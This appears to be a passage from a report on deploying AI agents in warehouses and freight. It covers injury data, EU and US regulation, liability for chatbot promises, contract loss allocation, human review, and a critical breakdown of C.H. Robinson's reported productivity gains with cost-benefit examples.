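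Amazon's figures are also compatible with the study. If half of the incidents recorded in 2019 caused missed work, then for every 100 incidents that year, those causing missed work fell from 50 to 15, while the rest fell only from 50 to 42. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with Amazon, since Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026) describes a long-term low in injuries and illnesses across US employers.

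The Senate HELP Committee's 2024 report describes an internal Amazon team, Project Soteria, that studied worker injuries and proposed ways to reduce them. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted a later set of these proposals. A second internal team reviewed Project Soteria's findings and instead blamed the injuries on workers' "frailty".

In a 2023 survey reported by CBS News, some Amazon workers said that monitoring made them feel they had to work faster, and the researchers linked this pressure to injury and burnout. Amazon dismissed the survey as one "done on social media by groups with an ulterior motive". Recruiting through social media can attract people with complaints, so the injury records are stronger evidence.

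A company installing an agent should record minor injuries and changes of duty by task and week, along with the work rate the agent set, because counting only missed workdays would have made Amazon's robotic warehouses look like a clear success.

### Which laws apply in December 2026

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Agents it covers | Agents it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for work | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Those that rank or monitor workers, or assign tasks by their behaviour | Those that book docks, track parcels or assign tasks by permit or location |
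| EU Platform Work Directive | Countries had until 2 December 2026; four met the deadline | Those that manage people working through a platform, such as app couriers | Those that manage a warehouse's ordinary employees |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Those that perform a safety function in a machine | Those that only plan work or routes |
| US state quota laws | In effect in six states | Those that set required work speeds in large warehouses | Those that set no work speed; in Connecticut, also those that manage drivers |

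The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk and permits them under stricter rules. In employment, these include using AI to make decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a logistics company's shift scheduler as an example. The scheduler ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and how often they accept shifts, then assigns the best shifts to the highest-ranked workers.

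The category excludes systems that assign work by availability, distance or possession of a forklift permit, and systems that track parcels and report a wrong route only to the employee in charge. By this reasoning, it would also exclude Amazon's Eluna when it handles stock tickets. An agent that moves people between areas would fall within the category if it chose them by picking speed, but probably not if it chose whoever was free and had the right permit.

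Under the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person approves its decisions. The Commission would also judge linked agents as one system, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent score workers and another assign shifts. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

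The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. From then on, people must be able to stop the system and override its output. Employers will have to assign trained overseers with the authority to do this, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision in advance. Systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing a system's language model, which companies do often, counts as such a change.

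Some parts of the Act already apply. Suppliers must design agents that talk to people, such as those that phone truck drivers for DHL, so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act also bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. EU data protection law generally entitles people to human intervention when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Employers remain responsible for health and safety whether a person or software sets the work rate.

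Couriers will get more specific rights from the Platform Work Directive. The directive covers companies that organise individuals' work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to do so. It clearly covers a food delivery app. Its application to a parcel company that plans routes for drivers it employs is less clear, and it would normally not cover a warehouse that assigns tasks to its own staff.

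The EU gig work directive gives workers the right to be told about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms also may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

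A courier's protection depends on the country, because EU governments must write the directive into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by 1 December. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) counted four on 3 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three. In countries that have not written the directive into law, a courier generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

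Robots and driverless vehicles come under machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the new regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation will become the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. The Commission still has to write the detailed AI requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

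Under the amended AI Act, a "safety component" is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people. An agent that only makes a fleet more efficient doesn't perform a safety function, but it could still qualify under the second test. This is unlikely for an agent that plans routes if the vehicles stop for pedestrians whatever it requests. An agent that can shorten the scanner zone might qualify. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it changes a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan and the change creates a new danger. This is another reason not to give agents access to safety settings.

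In the United States, the most specific laws concern quotas. The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists California, New York, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut as the states with special rules for warehouses. Rhode Island's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California acted first, in 2021, and according to Mondaq, the next four laws date from between June 2023 and January 2025.

Connecticut's warehouse quota law is the newest in effect. According to the law firm Littler, it covers employers with at least 250 employees at one warehouse distribution centre in the state, or 1,000 across all their centres there, and excludes drivers who travel to and from the site. *Connecticut Adopts Warehouse Quota Law*, from CBIA, the state's main business association, describes a quota as a standard for speed or for the number of tasks in a set time. Employers must give workers a written description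 of each quota and the consequences of missing it. They must also keep data on each person's work speed, which workers can request, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Limits Production Quotas for Warehouse Workers*. Today's General Counsel's *Connecticut Requires Productivity Quota Disclosure for Warehouse Employees* (2026) reports that penalties can reach $3,000 per violation and that workers can sue.

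These quota laws don't mention language models, but an agent that requires 130 picks an hour sets a quota just as a manager would. An agent that only decides which pallet to move next probably doesn't set one, unless it also gives workers a deadline. A target that changes every hour would be hard to describe in a written notice, so a company could instead publish one maximum rate and let the agent vary the target below it.

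### Who answers for an agent's promise

A company generally can't avoid responsibility for a promise by blaming its software. The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But according to a page the chatbot linked to, the airline didn't give this discount after travel.

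Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The customer, Moffatt, received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and a business customer might find it harder to show that relying on a chatbot was reasonable. But later rulings have been similar. Later that month, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service liable for a false report that its software had published automatically. In July 2024, a US federal court let a job applicant's discrimination case against the software supplier Workday go ahead, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent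 (in the legal sense of a representative) of the employers that used its screening tools. The decision didn't establish that Workday had discriminated, but it shows that suppliers can't assume only their customers will face claims.

Agents can also make binding contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A company's internal limits may not protect it. If the paper distributor's agent orders a $350 van from its usual account, the carrier may be entitled to payment even though the agent's limit was $200, because the carrier had no way to know about it.

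The law is more complicated when an agent makes an obvious mistake. In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, because the programs did exactly what their code required. This test is harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour nobody wrote out in advance. If an agent offers to ship a $1,800 load for $18, a customer who realises the price is a mistake may be unable to enforce the contract in many legal systems, but the company would be unwise to rely on that.

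### How contracts divide the loss

Contracts decide who ends up paying for most business losses. Suppose an agent releases one depositor's goods, worth $80,000, to the wrong driver. The storage contract limits the warehouse's liability to $50,000 per incident, and the software contract limits the supplier's to one year's fees, $12,000. If both limits hold and nobody has insurance, the losses are:

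| Party | Pays or recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Depositor | Recovers $50,000 from the warehouse | $30,000 |
| Warehouse company | Pays $50,000, recovers $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Software supplier | Pays $12,000 | $12,000 |

Software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees for a certain period and exclude indirect losses, such as a customer's lost sales. A warehouse company that promises its customers more compensation than it can recover from the supplier pays the difference itself. Before giving an agent authority over customers' goods, the company should compare its supplier and customer contracts and ask its insurer whether the policy covers decisions made by software.

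The software contract should also state who is responsible for a fault that occurs after the supplier changes the model, and how quickly the supplier must hand over its logs. Without those logs, the warehouse company may be unable to prove whether the fault came from the model, the company's own instructions or a wrong stock count. A supplier can reasonably refuse to pay for losses that result from limits the warehouse company set too high.

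In the United States, an injured employee usually receives workers' compensation regardless of fault and in return generally can't sue the employer, but may be able to sue the maker of a defective machine. An EU directive on product liability allows similar claims over defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, without requiring the injured person to prove that the maker was careless. A liability limit agreed between two companies can't reduce what either owes an injured worker under that directive.

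### Is review after the action enough?

Unions want people to control decisions about workers, at least serious ones, before they take effect. The European Trade Union Confederation calls for a "human in control" principle and a separate EU law on software that manages workers. In the United States, unions have concentrated on work rates. Union members joined the signing ceremony for Connecticut's law, which Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) say should reduce injuries and protect meal and bathroom breaks. Amazon workers in New York secured a state investigation of their warehouse after injuries there, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* (2026). The workers say the company ignored state safety laws.

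Employers generally prefer more freedom. BusinessEurope, which represents European employers' federations, argues that existing laws cover the risks and that another law would add costs. Amazon says that managers make the final staffing decisions in its tests. If so, these decisions require human approval before action, but Amazon's internal plans to enforce the software's recommendations would leave managers less room to disagree.

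The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls for transparency and human oversight when software manages workers, but doesn't require a person to approve every decision in advance. Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. For other significant decisions, such as a refusal to pay for a job, workers can ask for an explanation and a review afterwards.

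That distinction makes sense for money, because a company can pay a courier the missing €40 a week later, but it works less well for physical harm. A review on Friday can lower the next week's picking rate, but it can't undo an injury from Wednesday. An agent could therefore choose the order of tasks or the time of a lunch break and have those decisions reviewed later. A higher work rate, a longer spell of heavy lifting or a new forklift route through an area where people walk needs approval in advance, or a limit that safety staff have already set.

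Approval also has to be more than a formality. The agent in San Francisco that dismissed a worker for lateness had lost track of its own attendance policy, and a manager who saw only its recommendation might have accepted it. Anyone deciding on a dismissal needs the attendance records, the policy, the worker's explanation and enough time to consider them.

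## Checking the reported gains and weighing them against the costs

C.H. Robinson (2026), a large American freight broker, reports that productivity in its two main businesses rose by more than 60% between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026. It credits its AI agents with part of the increase. Over the same years the company cut staff and adopted new management methods, so the 60% figure doesn't show how much the agents contributed. Even a gain that clearly comes from an agent is worthwhile only if it exceeds the cost of the agent's errors and of the people who oversee it.

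### Questions to ask of a reported gain

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What did the company count? | Automated tasks, hours, costs and profit can move in different directions |
| What is the baseline? | A gain since an unusually bad month is partly a return to normal |
| What is the comparison group? | Sites without the agent may have improved too |
| How long is the period? | A quiet spring doesn't show how the agent copes with December |
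| What else changed? | Job cuts, new prices or the sale of a business can produce the same gain |
| Did service hold? | Late and wrong deliveries may cost more than the agent saves |
| Who reports it? | Vendors and executives benefit from a good number |

Companies often report how many tasks an agent has taken over, but that count is a poor measure of the money saved. Suppose a broker's staff make 4,000 checks a month on whether trucks have collected their freight, at three minutes each, and an agent takes over 95% of them. The agent then does 3,800 checks and frees 190 hours of staff time. If staff spend 40 hours reviewing its work, the saving falls to 150 hours, worth $4,500 at $30 an hour. The broker benefits only if it pays for fewer hours or gives staff other useful work.

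Spread over 10,000 shipments, $4,500 is 45 cents a shipment, or 30 cents after $1,500 in running costs. If competition forces the broker to cut its prices by 20 cents a shipment, its profit rises by $1,000 a month. All of these figures are correct, but a company is more likely to put the 95% in a press release.

### What C.H. Robinson's agents do

C.H. Robinson's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US stock market regulator, describes more than 30 AI agents connected to the company's TMS that give customers price quotes, process orders and set pickup and delivery appointments. In 2025 the company managed about 37 million shipments for 75,000 customers, mostly on other firms' trucks, ships and planes. It extended its AI to ocean freight, air freight and customs clearance in October 2026 (C.H. Robinson, 2026).

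The agents complete transactions in seconds, too fast for a person to approve each one. This gives a quoting agent a lot of authority, because the broker often promises a price before it knows what the truck will cost. The broker buys most truck transport at the market price of the day, even for customers with a fixed rate, and must pay the carrier regardless of what it charged the customer. The company's North American trucking unit keeps about 15 cents of every dollar it charges, before paying its own staff, so an agent that quotes 15% too low gives up that entire margin.

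The company's separate pricing engine, rather than the language model, probably sets the price. The engine is built on statistical models and already sends quotes directly to customers' software. An agent could read a customer's email, pass the details to the engine and send back the quote. If so, the agent would make quoting faster, but any increase in profit per quote would come from the engine.

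### How shipments per person can rise

C.H. Robinson measures employee productivity in shipments per person per day. If volume grows by a share v and the company cuts a share h of its staff, the change in shipments per person is

(1 + v) ÷ (1 − h) − 1.

When volume grows by 3% and staff numbers fall by 11%, this comes to 1.03 ÷ 0.89 − 1, or about 16%. The result is the same whether agents took over the work, the remaining employees worked harder, contractors did part of it, or the company had too many people to begin with. Very different companies can report the same gain:

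| Change in volume | Change in staff | Change in shipments per person |
|---|---|---|
| +16% | none | +16% |
| +3% | −11% | +16% |
| none | −14% | +16% |
| −20% | −31% | +16% |

Without any growth, a 60% gain requires 37.5% fewer staff.

A change in the mix of freight also affects shipments per hour. Suppose a team handles 100 full truckloads at 30 minutes each and 100 small shipments at ten minutes each. The next month it handles 80 truckloads and 140 small shipments. Shipments per hour rise by about 16%, although nobody works faster.

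The 3% and 11% are close to C.H. Robinson's own figures for the third quarter of 2025, but those figures cover different parts of its operations. The 3% is growth in the North American trucking unit, according to FreightWaves' *First look*, which adds that the company doesn't reveal specific volume numbers. C.H. Robinson reported a 10.8% fall in average headcount for the whole company, which had sold its European trucking business that February. Using both figures to calculate productivity would count staff departures in Europe as a productivity gain in North America.

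According to the annual report, the North American unit's volume rose by 1.0% in 2025 while its average headcount fell by 9.4%, from 5,696 to 5,158. Shipments per person therefore rose by about 11.5%, which matches the double-digit gain that C.H. Robinson (2026) announced for the unit in January.

The other main unit, Global Forwarding, arranges ocean freight, air freight and customs clearance. The company reports a high single-digit gain for the unit in 2025, but this is harder to reproduce. Headcount fell by 8.4%, ocean volume by 4.5% and air volume by 11.5%, while customs volume rose by 1.0%. Dividing each service's volume by the unit's total staff gives gains of 4% for ocean freight and 10% for customs, and a loss of 3% for air freight. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how the company weights the three services.

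### What else changed after 2022

C.H. Robinson's language-model agents almost certainly came after the baseline at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was one month old. By the third quarter of 2023, shipments per person were already up 18% that year, against a target of 15%, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson has weak quarter as expected, but productivity rises*. If the 60% uses the same measure, the increase since then is about 36%. Early AI tools may have contributed to the 18%, but cutting staff in a weak market would also have raised shipments per person.

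The end of 2022 also came just after a boom in freight. The company's adjusted gross profit from full truckloads (roughly, what customers pay minus what carriers charge) fell from $1.56 billion in 2022 to $1.04 billion in 2023. A broker that hires for a boom has more people than it needs when the boom ends, so some of the later gain may simply be a return to normal staffing.

Reports of "productivity" gains don't always make clear which measure they use. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast* reports that from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the company's internal measures of efficiency rose 55%, while shipments per person per day in its North American unit rose 40%. If the unit's later figure of more than 60% also refers to shipments per person per day, that measure rose by at least another 14% in three quarters.

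Average headcount across the whole company fell from 16,041 in 2023 to 12,733 in 2025, a drop of about 21%. The 2025 decline of 1,653 people included 538 in the North American unit, 394 in Global Forwarding and 721 in the rest of the company, which included head-office staff and the European business. The sale may therefore explain much of the fall across the company, but it doesn't explain the fall in North America. The North American unit also spent less on temporary workers, so it doesn't appear to have replaced its employees with them.

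Agents may have made the job cuts possible, but the ratio would look the same if a company cut jobs first and found out afterwards whether the remaining staff could cope.

C.H. Robinson also adopted lean management, a method from car manufacturing in which staff continually look for waste and remove the causes of problems. Its overall strategy, which it calls "Lean AI", combines lean methods, custom-built AI (including the agents) and the expertise of its people. Chief executive Dave Bozeman credits Lean AI with the company's results, but that doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

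### From productivity to profit

The annual report makes it possible to follow one year's productivity gain in the North American unit through to profit. The per-shipment and per-person figures below are calculations from its accounts:

| North American unit, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Shipments per person | +11.5% |
| Personnel cost per shipment | −4.8% |
| Operating cost per shipment, excluding payments to carriers | −3.3% |
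| Operating profit | +17.0% |

Shipments per person rose more than twice as much as personnel cost per shipment fell, because the average cost of an employee went up by about 6%, to roughly $125,000. The people who stayed may have been more senior or earned larger bonuses. That average cost also includes severance pay and a share of the company's stock awards.

Operating profit rose by $90.5 million. Only $25.6 million of this, or 28%, came from lower personnel costs, as fewer people handled more shipments. Almost all the rest came from a larger gap between what customers paid and what carriers charged. The company attributes that gap mainly to better pricing models, which can react to the market more quickly. Agents that send out more quotes may also have helped.

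Company-wide operating profit rose by $125.8 million. More than a third of that increase arose because C.H. Robinson had recorded a $44.5 million loss on its European business in 2024, the year used for comparison. That part of the increase would have appeared even if nobody had worked differently.

The gain has also cost money. C.H. Robinson spent $30.0 million on severance and related personnel costs in 2025, after $24.1 million in 2024. Quartr's *C. H. Robinson (CHRW) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists a further $50 million to $75 million in expected restructuring charges over three years. The annual cost of software the company built to serve customers and carriers rose from $33.6 million in 2023 to $58.3 million in 2025. That cost covers much more than agents, but the company's preferred measure, adjusted gross profit, excludes it.

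C.H. Robinson's latest results are strong but don't settle whether the reported gains are real. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 29.5% to $5.36 billion while the operating margin stayed at 5.1%, according to StockStory's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) reports upbeat Q3 2026* (2026). Net profit rose about 22%, from $163 million (AP's *C.H. Robinson*, 2025) to $198.5 million (dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income*, 2026).

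Freight prices had already climbed sharply by the second quarter, and a broker's revenue includes the money it passes on to carriers. A broker that arranges 100 loads at $1,300 each instead of $1,000 brings in 30% more revenue for the same work. The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026) gives a 28.5% rise in gross profit per tonne of air freight, which could have come from a better pricing model or from higher prices in a tighter market.

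Comparisons may soon become harder. Quartr also lists a deal with RXO, a rival broker, that is meant to produce about $300 million in synergies (savings and extra income from combining two businesses). If the two workforces merge, shipments per person will change regardless of what the AI agents do.

### Faster quotes and fewer missed pickups

C.H. Robinson says AI improves how people work. "This is not about automating tasks or taking people out of the process," said Arun Rajan, the chief strategy and innovation officer, when the company announced the 60% figure. But in January the company had listed separating headcount from volume growth among the benefits of its agents and lean methods. Both statements can be true if the business grows quickly, because the same staff can handle more freight. But in 2025 the North American unit hardly grew, and about nine tenths of its gain in shipments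 per person came from having fewer people.

The best evidence for the company's explanation is that it now produces quotes faster. New agents for global freight have cut the time to produce a quote from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). Job cuts alone would be unlikely to do this, since a smaller team would normally take longer to answer. But a fast quote can still be a bad one, so judging whether the speed is valuable would require knowing how many quotes customers accept and how much profit those loads make.

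C.H. Robinson also has agents that deal with missed pickups of small shipments, which share a truck with other customers' freight. It reports that they automated 95% of the checks on these pickups and reduced return trips by 42%. The second figure is more useful because it measures a result, and a carrier that makes fewer wasted trips saves fuel and drivers' time. But it is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the agents started after an unusually bad month, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Return trips would also fall if an agent wrongly cancelled pickups, and customers would then wait longer for their goods to leave.

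These examples make it likely that the agents save a substantial amount of work, but they don't show how much of the 60% the agents caused. The published figures are compatible with agents producing most of the gain since 2023 or a much smaller share of it.

### What a fair test would look like

A company can separate an agent's effect from other causes of a gain by giving the agent to some teams before others. Suppose a broker with 24 similar teams draws lots to decide which 12 get the agent in January and which 12 get it in July. By June, shipments per person have risen by 12% in the teams with the agent and 7% in the others. Both groups had the same market, prices and management, so the agent added about five percentage points, although the first group could truthfully report a 12% gain.

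This estimate is still rough. If changes in productivity typically differ by about six points from team to team, the margin of error is around five points either way, and the true contribution could be from almost nothing to ten points. The evidence becomes stronger if the other teams catch up after July. Drawing lots matters because managers who choose the teams themselves may start with the best ones.

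Alibaba's packing software was tested in a randomised trial of this kind, and packing time for the targeted packages was 4.5% lower. That is much less than 60%, but the random assignment makes it likely that the software caused the reduction. Language-model agents could be tested the same way, but the trial doesn't establish whether they work, because Alibaba's software wasn't one.

The other evidence on agents is weaker. DHL's call volumes are targets, the typical 20% gain in the MIT and Mecalux survey is self-reported, and the 80% saving in the Beer Game is simulated. None of these figures measures what an agent saves in a working warehouse compared with a similar one without an agent.

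An outside audit helps only with the figures it covers. C.H. Robinson's auditors examine its financial statements, so its 2025 personnel costs of $1.37 billion are well supported, but those statements don't include shipments per person per day. A customer or investor who wanted to rely on that measure could ask for an independent check of who counts as a person, which shipments count, and whether either definition has changed since 2022.

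### Put service beside cost

A warehouse can save money by serving customers worse, but the resulting losses can exceed the savings. Suppose an agent lowers the cost of handling an order from $6.00 to $5.50, which saves $5,000 a month on 10,000 orders, while on-time delivery falls from 96% to 94%. That makes 200 more orders late each month. If each late order costs the company $40 in refunds, phone calls and lost business, it loses $8,000 a month, which is $3,000 more than it saves.

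The company therefore needs service figures for the same orders and the same months as the savings. Each of them can mislead:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| On-time delivery | Orders that arrive by the time the company first promised | An agent that postpones the promised time makes late orders look punctual |
| Order accuracy | Orders with the right goods, quantity and address | Customers don't report every small mistake |
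| Claims | Number and value of claims for loss or damage per 1,000 shipments | Claims can arrive weeks after delivery |
| Quotes | Share that customers accept, and profit on those loads | Prices that are too low win business and lose money |

The late truck of printer paper shows why the first promised delivery date matters. If the agent tells the customer that the paper will arrive on Friday instead of Thursday, and it does, the TMS may record an on-time delivery even though the customer waited an extra day.

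C.H. Robinson's freight volume is some indirect evidence about its service. By the second quarter of 2026, volume in its North American unit had outperformed the Cass Freight Shipment Index, which tracks freight shipments across the market, for 13 quarters in a row. That would be surprising if service had become much worse, because customers can easily switch brokers. But low prices can also win freight, so a customer should still ask for on-time delivery and claims data from before and after the company introduced the agents.

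### A monthly balance for 10,000 decisions

Once a company has measured an agent's savings and errors, it can subtract the cost of the errors from the savings. In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month that used to take staff four minutes each, which saves $20,000 at $30 an hour. The agent gets 1% of them wrong, compared with 0.6% for staff, and an average error costs $80. The company should subtract only the $3,200 cost of the 40 additional errors, because staff would have made the other 60.

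Oversight and running costs come to $5,500 a month. The 39 hours of review worked out earlier for 10,000 decisions cost $1,560 at $40 an hour. Staff spend another 40 hours, or $1,600, on cases the agent escalates. Model fees, software and maintenance make up the other $2,340. The company also expects one serious failure a year, such as a wrong price sent to hundreds of customers, at a cost of $60,000, or an average of $5,000 a month.

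| Monthly item | Agent gets 1% wrong | Agent gets 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Additional errors | −$3,200 | −$19,200 |
| Review, escalation and running costs | −$5,500 | −$5,500 |
| Share of one serious failure a year | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| **Net result** | **$6,300** | **−$9,700** |

The agent breaks even at an error rate of about 1.8%, and one month's review isn't enough to tell whether its actual rate is above or below that. Three bad decisions in the monthly sample of 300 are consistent with an error rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%, which means anything from a gain of $12,700 to a loss of $8,900 a month. After a year of such samples, 36 bad decisions in 3,600 would narrow the range to roughly 0.7% to 1.4%, which means a gain of between $3,100 and $8,700 a month.

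The company has to check its staff's decisions in the same way. Many companies have never measured how often their clerks make mistakes, and a wrong guess can change the estimated gain. If staff actually get 1.2% of decisions wrong, the agent makes fewer errors than they do and the net gain rises to $11,100.

Serious failures are even harder to estimate. In a month without one, the gain is $11,300. If failures happen at random and average one a year, the company has about a 37% chance of having none in a given year. It could then conclude that the agent's monthly gain is almost twice its true average. With two serious failures a year, the average monthly gain would be $1,300.

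The $20,000 is also a real saving only if the company uses the time saved. If half of that time goes to longer breaks between tasks, the gain of $6,300 becomes a loss of $3,700. Longer breaks may make people less tired and reduce mistakes, but the company would have to measure that benefit before counting it.

An agent can produce a net gain overall while losing money on one kind of decision. Suppose 8,000 of the monthly decisions are dock appointments, where an error costs $20, and 2,000 are stock corrections, where an error costs $120. The agent gets 40 appointments and 60 corrections wrong, while staff would have got 24 and 36 wrong. Using the agent for corrections saves $4,000 in staff time but adds $2,880 in error costs. If the yearly failure, which averages $5,000 a month, also begins with a wrong stock correction, the company loses $3,880 a month on corrections before any review costs.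 Returning them to staff would raise its monthly net gain from $6,300 to at least $10,180.

### Costs outside the balance

The company also has to pay to connect the agent to the WMS, TMS and ERP system, test it and train staff. This might cost $90,000, which a gain of $6,300 a month would repay in just over 14 months. If the supplier replaces the language model after a year, the company may have to repeat much of the testing.

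If staff forget how to make the agent's decisions by hand, the company loses no money until the agent stops. It can keep those skills up by having people make a day's 500 decisions by hand once a quarter, which takes about 33 hours and costs $1,000, or roughly $330 a month. Skipping the practice makes the monthly balance of gains and costs look slightly better, but a failure that should last a day may then last a week.

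Some costs fall on people outside the company. A driver who waits two hours because of a wrong dock time may not be paid for the wait, and a customer who loses a day's work may never claim compensation. Severance pay may not cover what employees lose when their jobs are cut. The company should at least record the number and type of these harms, since they will otherwise count as zero in a dollar comparison. Such a comparison may also omit some benefits, such as business won through faster quotes.

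Other harms should not be weighed against savings at all. Suppose a higher picking rate saves a warehouse $12,000 a month, and the resulting sprains cost it $4,000 in medical bills and lighter duties. The company still gains $8,000 a month, but its pickers suffer the injuries. The limits that safety staff set on work rates, lifting and vehicle traffic should therefore hold however much an exception would save. So should the ban on changing machines' safety settings and the identity checks on drivers and payments. An agent should also have no authority to show one depositor's data to another, dismiss workers, treat workers or customers in ways the law forbids, or commit the company to a loss it might not survive.

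A company can weigh the cost of an agent's ordinary mistakes against the savings from using it. If a pallet arrives a day late, the company can compensate the customer, record the payment as a cost of using the agent, and check at the end of the month whether the savings still cover it.
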